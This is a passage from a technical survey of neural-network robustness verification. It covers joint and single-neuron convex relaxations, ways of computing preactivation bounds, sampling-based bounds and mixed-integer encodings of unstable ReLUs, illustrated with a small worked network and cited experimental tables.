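*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) compared output bounds on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. A probabilistic method produced bounds that were tighter than α-CROWN's but still enclosed the exact ones, so α-CROWN's bounds were not exact on that network either, even with tuned slopes. Because the comparison concerns output bounds, it does not update the factor of two that Tjeng and colleagues found for radii.

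### Relaxing several neurons together

One way past the barrier is to relax neurons jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a method called k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of k neurons. Their worked example has the same z1 and z2 as the small network, on the same square. Besides the separate bounds, the verifier computes bounds on sums and differences, such as z1 + z2 ≤ 2, which cut the box down to the diamond. The joint relaxation then contains the inequality

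2a1 + 2a2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2

Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, this means a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1. The bound on w_2.5 falls from 1.5 to its true maximum of 0.5, so m ≥ 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which proves that the small network is robust.

Analyzing k unstable neurons together takes a lot of computation because each may be active or inactive, which makes 2^k cases. The outputs are linear in the preactivations in each case, and the verifier computes the convex hull of all the cases, the smallest convex set that contains them. Stable neurons don't add cases, but a layer with 30 unstable neurons has more than a billion. Singh and colleagues therefore computed the hull directly only for pairs and triples, and approximated larger groups by combining smaller ones. They grouped neurons with large triangle areas together to gain the most precision.

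On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015, the box formed by the output bounds had a volume of 4.5 × 10^14 with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so its volume shrinks much more than its sides do. The typical side was about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with triples than with separate triangles.

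Joint relaxation is still slow enough that verifiers limit its use. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes choosing a small subset of neurons with a heuristic, computing joint bounds for those, and relaxing the rest one at a time.

### Using the inputs of a single neuron

Joint relaxation of unstable neurons cannot help when there is only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as

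max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The only unstable neuron has z = x1 − x2, with bounds −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum output is 1.

Using a different network to compute the same function doesn't always remove the error. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every input box. This is surprising because the maximum never decreases when an input grows, so its exact range on a box can be computed from two corners. However, every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has some ReLU network for which the triangle bounds are exact.

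The triangle loses precision here because it uses only z, not the separate values of x1 and x2. Since x2 ≥ 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1. Since x1 ≤ 1, it is also at most 1 − x2. Both inequalities hold on the whole box, and the second bounds the output by x2 + (1 − x2) = 1, which is the exact maximum. The triangle's upper line is the average of the two bounds.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, find all such inequalities for any ReLU neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, these inequalities describe the tightest convex relaxation of the neuron as a function of its inputs. The improvement over the triangle at a single point can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of inequalities can grow much faster, from two for a neuron with two inputs to 1,260 for ten inputs and about 1.8 million for twenty.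 The verifier does not have to list them all, because an algorithm can find the one that a given point violates most, and its running time is proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier can solve a relaxed problem, add the inequalities that its solution violates and solve again.

They built two verifiers on this idea. FastC2V works by substitution and replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated inequality, while OptC2V adds the inequalities to the triangle linear program. The table gives each method's average time per image and the number of images it certified, out of the correctly classified ones among the first 1,000 test images. The first network (ε = 0.026) has six layers of 100 neurons and was trained without adversarial training. The second (ε = 0.3) is a convolutional network with certified training, which optimizes a proven bound.

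| Method | Certified, 6 × 100 | Time | Certified, convolutional | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, one lower line | 160 | 0.7 s | 652 | 7.4 s |
| Triangle linear program | 201 | 50.5 s | 743 | 24.9 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s | 691 | 16.3 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 s | 771 | 102.0 s |
| kPoly, built on k-ReLU | 441 | – | 736 | – |
| No adversarial example found | 842 | – | 831 | – |

On the first network, FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program in about a sixth of the time. It did so on six of the seven networks in the experiment, all except the convolutional network in the table. Using one well-chosen inequality that involves the neuron's inputs can therefore certify more images than the best possible use of the triangle. OptC2V and kPoly still certified only about half of the images on which the attack had failed.

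Relaxing neurons jointly and using a neuron's inputs remove different errors. In the small network, the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still allow a1 = a2 = 1 at the centre of the square, so w_2.5 can reach 1.5. To rule out that point, the verifier has to relax z1 and z2 together.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could relax all the neurons of a layer jointly and take the exact convex hull. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives exact bounds on each logit and margin, because these are linear functions of the hidden neurons' outputs and a linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull.

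With more layers it can fail. Mao and colleagues start from the square −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1 and a first layer with outputs

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5), u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). No input gives (1, 1), because u1 + u2 is at most 1 whenever both are positive. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it belongs to every convex set that contains those two points. If the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, the true minimum is 1, while the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0.

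Mao and colleagues prove that for every input polytope with more than one point and every error size, some ReLU network makes even the best layer-by-layer relaxation err by at least that much. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant makes the error arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that treat several consecutive layers together, as long as each group contains at most a fixed fraction, below 100%, of the network's layers. The proof inserts layers that copy their input between the two parts of the network that the relaxation would have to consider together. The limit therefore applies beyond relaxations of one neuron at a time, and Mao and colleagues propose calling it the universal convex barrier.

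One way to make whole-layer relaxation complete is to replace the network with a suitable equivalent one. Such a network always exists, but the proof constructs it by clipping the outputs at their exact minimum and maximum, which are the values the verifier must compute. For the triangle relaxation, by contrast, no suitable network exists even for the maximum of two inputs.

Alternatively, the verifier can divide the input set into finitely many convex polytopes that together produce every possible output. For each piece, the set of preactivations at every layer and the set of outputs must be convex polytopes. The smallest lower bound over the pieces is then the exact minimum. In the small network, the whole square meets this condition even though three neurons are unstable. The first-layer preactivations are affine functions of the input, and the second-layer ones differ from each other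 only by constants, so their joint values form a line segment. Most networks need many pieces. A piece on which every neuron is stable always qualifies because the network is affine there, and branch and bound can produce such pieces by splitting on unstable neurons.

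## Computing preactivation bounds, and stable neurons that look unstable

A first-layer preactivation is an affine function of the input, so its range on a ball has an exact formula. A second-layer preactivation is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, and it bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive. Because of these bends, it may take its extreme values inside the ball, whereas an affine function takes them on the boundary. In the small network, w_2.5 has its minimum of −0.5 at the centre of the square.

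Finding the minimum and maximum of such a function is NP-hard in general and can require checking very many combinations of phases. Verifiers therefore usually compute looser bounds.

### Why the error goes only one way

Bounds are sound if l is at most the true minimum and u is at least the true maximum. If a neuron is unstable, every sound l is negative and every sound u is positive, so no sound method can label it stable.

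With sound bounds, the only possible mistake is labeling a stable neuron possibly unstable. U, the number of possibly unstable neurons, is therefore never smaller than the number of unstable ones, whichever method computes the bounds. The mistake makes verification less precise or slower, but it cannot make a proof wrong. If two methods give different sound bounds for a neuron, the verifier can safely keep the higher l and the lower u.

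The second layer of the small network shows how much the labels depend on the method. Its four neurons are

w_c = a1 + a2 − a3 + c, for c = 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5

On the square of radius 1 the true range of w_c is c − 3 to c − 2, so only w_2.5 is unstable.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method carries one interval per neuron from each layer to the next. If a preactivation lies between l and u, the ReLU's output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). To get a lower bound on a preactivation in the next layer, the verifier takes the low end of each input that has a positive weight and the high end of each input that has a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then

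lower bound = W⁺ a_low + W⁻ a_high + b

upper bound = W⁺ a_high + W⁻ a_low + b

In the small network, a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, and a3 lies between 2 and 4. This gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 4 + c = c − 4 and an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 2 + c = c + 2. The interval contains zero for all four values of c, so all four neurons are possibly unstable.

The upper bound is too high because it combines a1 = a2 = 2, which requires x1 = 2, with a3 = 2, which requires x1 = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the three outputs as independent, although they depend on the same two inputs. This causes no error in the first layer's bounds, because the coordinates of an L_∞ ball vary independently.

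Computing these bounds takes a few matrix–vector products per layer. For a layer of n neurons that follows another layer of n, this is on the order of n² multiplications, about as much work as running the network.

Xiao and colleagues use an improved version that avoids treating some dependent quantities as independent. If a neuron is always active, its output equals its preactivation, so the verifier can substitute the preactivation's formula and cancel terms. In their example, one input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons with preactivations x + 2 and −x + 2, and the next layer adds their outputs. Naive interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 3 and 5. Because both neurons are always active, the sum is exactly (x + 2) + (−x + 2) = 4.

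The improvement requires about d² matrix–matrix products for a network of d layers, and more memory. It tightens the bounds only if there are several always-active neurons whose terms can cancel. The first layer of the small network has only one always-active neuron, z3, so the improved bounds on w_c are still c − 4 to c + 2.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with an affine function of the input instead of a number. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which builds this function backwards. DeepPoly uses back-substitution too. A lower bound on one preactivation takes four steps:

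1. Write the preactivation as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the layer before.
2. Replace each of those outputs with a line in its own preactivation. Use the line below the ReLU if the output's coefficient is positive and the line above it if the coefficient is negative. A stable ReLU needs no approximation.
3. Substitute the formula for those preactivations, collect terms, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
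4. Minimize the resulting affine function over the ball. The minimum is its value at the centre minus ε times the dual norm of its coefficients, as for a first-layer neuron.

For an upper bound, the choice of lines is reversed and the last step is a maximization.

In the small network, a3 = x1 + 3 exactly, because z3 is always active. The upper lines for z1 and z2 give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2, so

w_c ≤ (x1 + 2) − (x1 + 3) + c = c − 1

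The x1 terms cancel, which cannot happen in interval arithmetic. If both lower lines have slope 0, or both have slope 1, the lower bound keeps an x1 term, as it did for w_2.5, and its minimum on the square is c − 4. If one line has slope 0 and the other has slope 1, the bound has x2 or −x2 in place of x1, and its minimum is still c − 4.

The bounds are now c − 4 to c − 1. The preactivation of w_0 therefore lies between −4 and −1, so w_0 is always inactive. Under these bounds, three neurons could still be unstable.

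Each hidden neuron needs its own back-substitution, because the signs of its coefficients determine which lines to use. A verifier handles a whole layer at once by multiplying matrices with one row per neuron. In a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons, each step back takes about n³ multiplications, for a total of about L²n³/2, compared with about Ln² for intervals. This is still practical for fairly large networks, and Zhang and colleagues report certifying one with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

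### Tuning the slopes

The lower bound c − 4 is loose only because of the slopes. With slopes α1 and α2 for z1 and z2,

w_c ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)x1 + (α1 − α2)x2 − 3 + c

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is

c − 3 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|

This is largest at α1 = α2 = 1/2, where it equals c − 3, the true minimum.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. Starting from α1 = α2 = 0, the gradient raises both slopes equally. If each step adds 0.25, the lower bound goes from c − 4 to c − 3.5 and then to c − 3. After the first step the lower bound on w_3.5 is already 0, which proves the neuron always active, so for that neuron the second step is unnecessary.

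With slopes of one half, the bounds are c − 3 to c − 1. Two neurons remain possibly unstable, w_1.5 (−1.5 to 0.5) and w_2.5 (−0.5 to 1.5).

Tuning the slopes multiplies the computation of the untuned method by the number of steps. The best slopes for one neuron's bound may not be the best for another's. The four neurons here can share slopes only because their preactivations differ by a constant.

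### Linear and integer programs

The next method computes the bounds by linear programming. For each neuron, a solver minimizes the preactivation in one linear program and maximizes it in another. Both programs contain all layers up to that neuron, with the triangle relaxation at every earlier neuron that is possibly unstable. The programs grow with depth, and solving them takes far longer than multiplying matrices.

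For w_c, the linear program gives the same bounds as the tuned slopes, c − 3 and c − 1. It cannot lower the upper bound because it still relaxes z1 and z2 separately.

For an exact answer, the verifier adds a 0–1 variable for each earlier neuron that is possibly unstable, which forces the solver to choose one phase or the other. Two such variables, for z1 and z2, are enough to get the true range c − 3 to c − 2. The upper bound on w_1.5 falls to −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive. (The joint relaxation of z1 and z2 gives the same upper bound.)

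In the worst case, solving an integer program takes time exponential in the number of 0–1 variables. But Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver need not finish. It maintains a proven bound that improves as it runs, so the verifier can stop it at any time and use the best bound so far.

| Method | Bounds on w_c | c = 0 | c = 1.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | Possibly unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
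| Intervals | c − 4 to c + 2 | −4 to 2 | −2.5 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 to 5.5 | 4 |
| Back-substitution, slopes 0 or 1 | c − 4 to c − 1 | −4 to −1 | −2.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 3 |
| Back-substitution, slopes 1/2 | c − 3 to c − 1 | −3 to −1 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| Linear program | c − 3 to c − 1 | −3 to −1 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| Integer program (true range) | c − 3 to c − 2 | −3 to −2 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |

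In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 MNIST networks. They bounded every neuron with linear programs and with integer programs, which can give exact bounds, and allowed up to an hour per bound. The linear bounds were mostly close to the integer ones, but the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, in a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the linear bound was twice as large as the integer one.

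Badilla and colleagues then used each set of bounds in verification problems with a one-hour limit that excluded the time spent computing the bounds. Integer bounds let the solver finish the most problems. Linear bounds did better overall at getting within 1% of the optimum, although integer bounds were best for the deepest networks. They suggest using bounds that take very little computation in the first layers, linear programs in the middle layers and integer programs in the deepest layers.

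Even when the relative gap is small, many stable neurons can be labeled unstable. An upper bound of −0.01 proves that a neuron is stable, but a slightly looser bound of 0.01 does not.

### How loose bounds in one layer loosen the next

The looseness builds up because each layer's bounds depend on those of earlier layers. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so widths never cancel. For w_c the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while the true range has width 1, so later layers' bounds are computed from an interval six times too wide.

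Back-substitution suffers too, because l and u determine the upper line of each relaxation. Consider the margin m = 0.75 − ReLU(w_2.5), which needs an upper bound on ReLU(w_2.5). A verifier can save time by computing the hidden bounds with intervals and back-substituting only once, from the output. With the interval bounds −1.5 and 4.5 for w_2.5, the upper line is

ReLU(w_2.5) ≤ 0.75 w_2.5 + 1.125

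Back-substitution then replaces w_2.5 with its bound of 1.5, so the ReLU's output is at most 2.25 and m ≥ −1.5. If the verifier had also computed the hidden bounds by back-substitution, they would have been −1.5 and 1.5, and the line would have been 0.5 w_2.5 + 0.75. The output would then be at most 1.5, giving m ≥ −0.75. Using interval arithmetic at every step gives m ≥ −3.75, while the true minimum of m is 0.25.

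A false label can also cause another one in the next layer. Suppose the small network had a third-layer neuron v = ReLU(w_1.5) − 0.4. Since w_1.5 is always inactive, v equals −0.4 on the whole square. But tuned slopes or a linear program give w_1.5 an upper bound of 0.5, so the upper bound on v is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and v looks unstable although it is constant.

### Stopping once the sign is certain

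A verifier could run the slowest method on every neuron, but most of that work would be wasted. Once l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the verifier can describe the ReLU exactly, and a tighter bound would not improve that description. Tjeng and colleagues therefore arrange the bounding methods from fastest to slowest and treat each neuron as follows:

1. Start with l = −∞ and u = ∞.
2. Compute an upper bound with the fastest method and keep it if it is lower than u. If u ≤ 0, stop: the neuron is always inactive.
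3. Compute a lower bound with the same method and keep it if it is higher than l. If l ≥ 0, stop: the neuron is always active.
4. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next method. If no method is left, the neuron is possibly unstable, and l and u are the bounds for its relaxation or its 0–1 variable.

Progressive bounds tightening computes preactivation bounds with intervals first, then with linear programs. On one MNIST network, going straight to linear programs roughly doubled the average time spent on bounds.

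All four second-layer neurons of the small network are still undecided after the interval stage. The linear program for the upper bound of w_0 gives −1, so the neuron is always inactive and the verifier doesn't need to compute its lower bound. For w_3.5, the verifier computes an upper bound of 2.5 and then a lower bound of 0.5, which shows that the neuron is always active. The other two neurons remain undecided after both linear programs, for a total of seven. An integer-programming stage would then need only three more problems, for the upper bound of w_1.5 and both bounds of w_2.5, compared with eight if it ran on every neuron.

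*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, AAAI 2025) applies the same principle within a single back-substitution. A fast forward pass first bounds every neuron below and above by affine functions of the input. These bounds are looser than those from back-substitution, but they determine the sign of many neurons, so only the remaining neurons go through back-substitution.

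During the backward pass, the method can pause at an intermediate layer and substitute the affine functions from the forward pass to express the bounds directly in terms of the input. The resulting provisional bound is usually tighter than the forward one and looser than the final one. If it proves a neuron stable, the method deletes that neuron's row from the matrix and continues with the smaller matrix, without losing precision.

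The paper's example begins with the same z1 and z2 as the small network, on the same square. The second layer computes a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, and one third-layer neuron adds the ReLUs of these two values. Neither ReLU output can be negative, so one step back already gives the neuron a lower bound of 0. The neuron is therefore always active, and the method can drop it without going back to the first layer.

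The shortcut requires extra computation, which grows with the number of input dimensions. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore estimate at each layer whether it will save more time than it takes. They tested the method on perturbations with few dimensions, such as changes in brightness, rather than on balls in which every pixel varies independently. On the image classifiers ResNet18 and ResNet34, which have 11.7 and 21.8 million parameters, it reduced running time by up to 39% and 35%, respectively. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it reduced running time by 16% at a radius of 0.001 but increased it by 18% at 0.01, where the backward pass showed few neurons to be stable. With the smallest perturbations, the forward pass had already shown most neurons in that network to be stable, so the shortcut could save little time.

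### How many stable neurons look unstable in practice

Xiao and colleagues counted possibly unstable neurons in MNIST networks with two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. For each radius, they trained two networks with adversarial training and the same pruning, and added a penalty on unstable neurons to one of them. The table gives the average number of possibly unstable neurons in the third layer, with the excess over the first column in brackets.

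| Network | Verifier's own bounds | Improved intervals | Naive intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, no penalty | 31.7 | 43.4 (+36.8%) | 70.0 (+120.5%) |
| ε = 0.1, penalty | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29.4%) | 33.5 (+128.5%) |
| ε = 0.2, no penalty | 37.9 | 48.9 (+28.9%) | 69.8 (+84.0%) |
| ε = 0.2, penalty | 24.1 | 28.4 (+18.1%) | 40.5 (+68.3%) |
| ε = 0.3, no penalty | 40.7 | 46.0 (+12.9%) | 48.3 (+18.5%) |
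| ε = 0.3, penalty | 28.6 | 31.2 (+8.9%) | 32.1 (+12.2%) |

At ε = 0.1, naive intervals more than doubled the count of unstable neurons in both networks. The largest overcount was 128.5% with naive intervals and 36.8% with improved intervals, but these figures come from different networks, so their ratio does not measure the benefit of the improved method. In the network where naive intervals overcounted by 128.5%, improved intervals overcounted by 29.4%.

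Most of the overcount is in the third layer. All three methods agree in the first layer, as they should, and in the second layer the excess stays below 2%. Because the second layer also contains most of the possibly unstable neurons, naive intervals raise the total over all three layers of the first network in the table only from about 278 to 320, or 15%. In a deeper network, more of the neurons would be in layers where intervals overcount heavily.

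Xiao and colleagues call the first column "exact", but they appear to have computed it with linear programs, the default in the verifier they used. Some of the neurons it counts as unstable may therefore be stable, like w_1.5, and the true overcount may be larger than the percentages indicate.

### Sampling as a check

Finding two points in the ball where a neuron's preactivation has opposite signs proves the neuron unstable on the ball, just as two training images can prove it unstable over all valid inputs. In the small network, w_2.5 is −0.5 at (0, 0) and 0.3 at (0.8, 0.4), so no bounding method, however precise, can prove it stable on the square.

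Sampling and sound bounds together put an upper limit on the overcount without solving any integer programs. If S neurons have preactivations of both signs on sampled inputs, and sound bounds leave U neurons possibly unstable, then the number of unstable neurons is between S and U, so at most U − S of the "unstable" labels are false. In the second layer of the small network, sampling gives S = 1 and linear programs give U = 2, so only w_1.5 is in doubt and needs a slower method.

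In high dimensions, if random samples all give a neuron's preactivation the same sign, that is only weak evidence that the neuron is stable. Take a neuron with preactivation x1 + x2 + … + x10 − 9, where each input lies between −1 and 1. The preactivation is −9 when every input is 0 and 1 when every input is 1, so the neuron is unstable. But it is positive only near the corner where every input is 1, in about one part in 3.7 billion of the input volume. Ten thousand uniform samples have roughly a 1 in 370,000 chance of including a positive value. A search that follows the gradient of the preactivation upward would go straight to that corner.

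*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* describes PT-LiRPA, a method that runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest preactivation of each neuron, and uses these in place of sound bounds when it relaxes the ReLUs. The rest of the calculation is ordinary back-substitution. Since a sampled range always lies inside the true one, the error is reversed, and an unstable neuron can look stable. If the verifier then replaces that neuron's ReLU with zero or the identity, it may report a false property as proved.

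The method gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof, in one of two forms. In the weaker form, n samples guarantee with probability 1 − Rⁿ that, for a single neuron, at least a fraction R of the ball gives preactivations inside the sampled range. About 4,600 samples are enough for 99% confidence that the range covers 99.9% of the ball, but the remaining 0.1% may still contain an adversarial example.

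The stronger form covers the whole ball by adding a margin to each sampled range. It calculates the margin from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. This assumes that the values near the end of the range follow a particular kind of distribution.

The paper's worked example shows both the gain and the risk. For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers, the true minimum output is −33. Intervals give −56, CROWN with interval bounds on the hidden neurons gives −42, and CROWN with sampled ranges and margins gives −34.9, which is much closer and still valid. But one of the hidden ranges is wrong. The second neuron of the second layer has the preactivation

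2 ReLU(2x1 + x2) + ReLU(−3x1 + 4x2)

and an upper bound of 19.92 after the margin. At the corner (2, 3) of the input region, its value is 2 × 7 + 6 = 20. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the final bound here, but a sound method would never produce it.

The confidence also has to cover every neuron at once. If each range fails with probability at most 2p, all the ranges in a network of m neurons hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 1,000 neurons and 99% confidence, p must be 0.000005, and the margins grow as p shrinks. On the MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA lost its advantage over α-CROWN when p fell below 0.005. Even at p = 0.005, the formula gives no guarantee for a network of that size. The paper also reports certified radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's, averaged over ten images per network, with an overall confidence of at least 99%. These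 radii are hard to reconcile with the lost advantage over α-CROWN, because that confidence requires p to be far below 0.005.

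## Unstable neurons as binary variables in mixed-integer programs

Once a verifier has sound bounds l and u for every neuron, it can encode the network as a mixed-integer program and avoid the error of the triangle relaxation. Each possibly unstable neuron gets a 0–1 variable for its phase, and solving the program exactly gives the true minimum of the margin.

### The encoding

Take a neuron with preactivation z, output y and bounds l < 0 < u. Let a be a variable that must equal 0 or 1. (It has nothing to do with a1 to a4, the first-layer outputs of the small network.) Four inequalities force y = max(z, 0):

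y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z ≥ l.

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes y ≤ u, which holds because z ≤ u.

The value of z determines a except at z = 0, where a can be 0 or 1 and y = 0 either way.

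This argument holds only if the bounds are sound. If u were 19.92 and some input produced z = 20, as in the example of sampled ranges, the constraint y ≤ u·a would exclude that input, and the solver could miss a counterexample there.

A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because a single equation, y = 0 or y = z, describes its output exactly. The constraints would allow the variable only one value. If l > 0, for example, a = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ z > 0, which is impossible.

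In the small network, linear programs do not rule out instability in three neurons that affect the margin: z1, z2 and w_2.5. The exact program therefore has three binary variables, and its minimum is 0.25.

### Why the constants matter

A solver usually starts by letting every binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which relaxes the problem to a linear program. If the resulting bound is inconclusive, the solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, solves a linear program for each case, and repeats this as needed. Each case is a node of the search tree, and a tighter relaxation usually means fewer nodes.

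For a single neuron, the limit u·a rises with a while the limit z − l(1 − a) falls. The largest possible y is where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the upper side of the triangle, so the relaxed encoding is exactly the triangle relaxation. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) explicitly proves this well-known result. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the integer formulation as the root of many verification algorithms.

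If the bounds prove a neuron stable, it needs no binary variable; otherwise, they determine how loose the relaxation is.

If l = −1 and u = 9, the relaxed encoding allows a = 0.1 and y = 0.9 at z = 0. A simpler encoding replaces l and u with −M and M for a common constant M, which must be at least 9 here. This encoding is still exact when a is 0 or 1, but its relaxation is much looser.

| z | True output | Largest relaxed y, l = −1 and u = 9 | Largest relaxed y, M = 9 |
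|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Tighter bounds can make a binary variable unnecessary even when the neuron stays unstable. Suppose the program for the small network treats z1 and z2 exactly but relaxes w_2.5. The preactivation w_2.5 then cannot exceed 0.5. With bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, the relaxation allows an output of 0.75, so the lower bound on m is 0, which does not prove robustness. If the upper bound were 1 instead, the output could be at most 0.67, so m would be at least 0.08, which would prove the network robust.

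Even with the best l and u, the relaxed encoding can be loose because, like the triangle, it does not account for the neuron's inputs separately. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example z = x1 + x2 − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0), the true output is 0, but the relaxed encoding allows 0.25.

### What happens without tight bounds

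Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of the bounds by removing one feature of their verifier at a time. They ran each version on an MNIST classifier with certified training, at ε = 0.1. Build time is the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is the time spent on the main integer program. All times are averages per image.

| Version | Build | Solve | Total | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
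|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Bounds over the whole input domain | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric constants | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 105 | 3% |

Skipping the interval stage changes only the cost of the bounds. The search explores the same number of nodes on average.

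The third version computes bounds that hold for every valid image and only afterwards adds the constraint that the input lies in the ball. The exact answer is the same, but neurons that are stable on the ball can look unstable, and the other neurons get wider bounds. Solving took about 700 times as long as with the full method. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent computing the reusable bounds, which is about 0.36 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. Even with this time included, building took less time than in the full method.

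The last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u for that neuron. Three earlier verifiers used symmetric constants. Most of the 4,598 seconds is build time, so the total overstates the effect on the search, although solving alone still took more than 1,500 times as long. The build time probably rose because the linear programs for later layers contain the relaxed encodings of earlier layers. Looser encodings give looser bounds, so more neurons need the slow linear programs.

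The full method spends 98% of its time computing bounds, which leaves little work for the solver. On average, only about 121 of the network's 4,804 ReLUs needed a binary variable, and the solver resolved more than 95% of the images without branching.

This is one network, and its training made it easy to bound. Badilla and colleagues found that crude constants did little harm on their shallower MNIST networks. With their simplest bounds, which use a single symmetric constant for a whole layer, the solver got within 1% of the optimum, as it did with bounds from linear or integer programs.

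Verification time also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for the table. The average time on the same network was 3.52 seconds with Gurobi, compared with 18.92 seconds with Cbc and 35.78 seconds with GLPK, which are both open source. GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images, so its results only narrowed the share of non-robust images to between 3.5% and 7.3%. The exact share is 4.38%.

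### Output labels that can never win

The verifier also has to compare the correct logit with the maximum of the others, which is another nonlinear operation. Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum with one binary variable for each logit. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, marking the largest logit.

Bounds can also remove binary variables that encode the maximum over logits. The verifier can drop any logit whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound without changing the maximum. Suppose three logits have bounds of 2 to 5, 1 to 3 and −4 to 1.5. The verifier can drop the third because it can never exceed the first. It has to keep the second, which might reach 3 while the first is only 2.

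If the correct logit's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other logit, the bounds rule out all the wrong labels and prove the image robust without any search. In the small network, the correct logit is always 0.75. Linear programs give the other logit an upper bound of 1.5, which is too high to rule out its label. The true upper bound of 0.5 would rule it out.

As with hidden neurons, the verifier can stop tightening a logit's bounds once it has eliminated that logit's label. In the network from the table, Tjeng and colleagues eliminated 6.57 labels per image on average. In another MNIST network, with 500 hidden neurons, they could not eliminate any.

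Bounding each logit separately can fail to rule out a wrong label whose logit is always below the correct one. If the correct logit is h + 1 and a wrong one is h, where h ranges from 0 to 10, the two intervals overlap even though the correct logit is always larger by 1. Bounding the difference directly, as in the minimization of M(y, y′), avoids this problem.

### Removing stable neurons before verification

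Stable neurons need no binary variables, but they still add continuous variables and constraints. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) remove most of these neurons before any verifier runs. The smaller network, which they call REDNet, computes the same outputs as the original for every input in the ball, apart from floating-point error.

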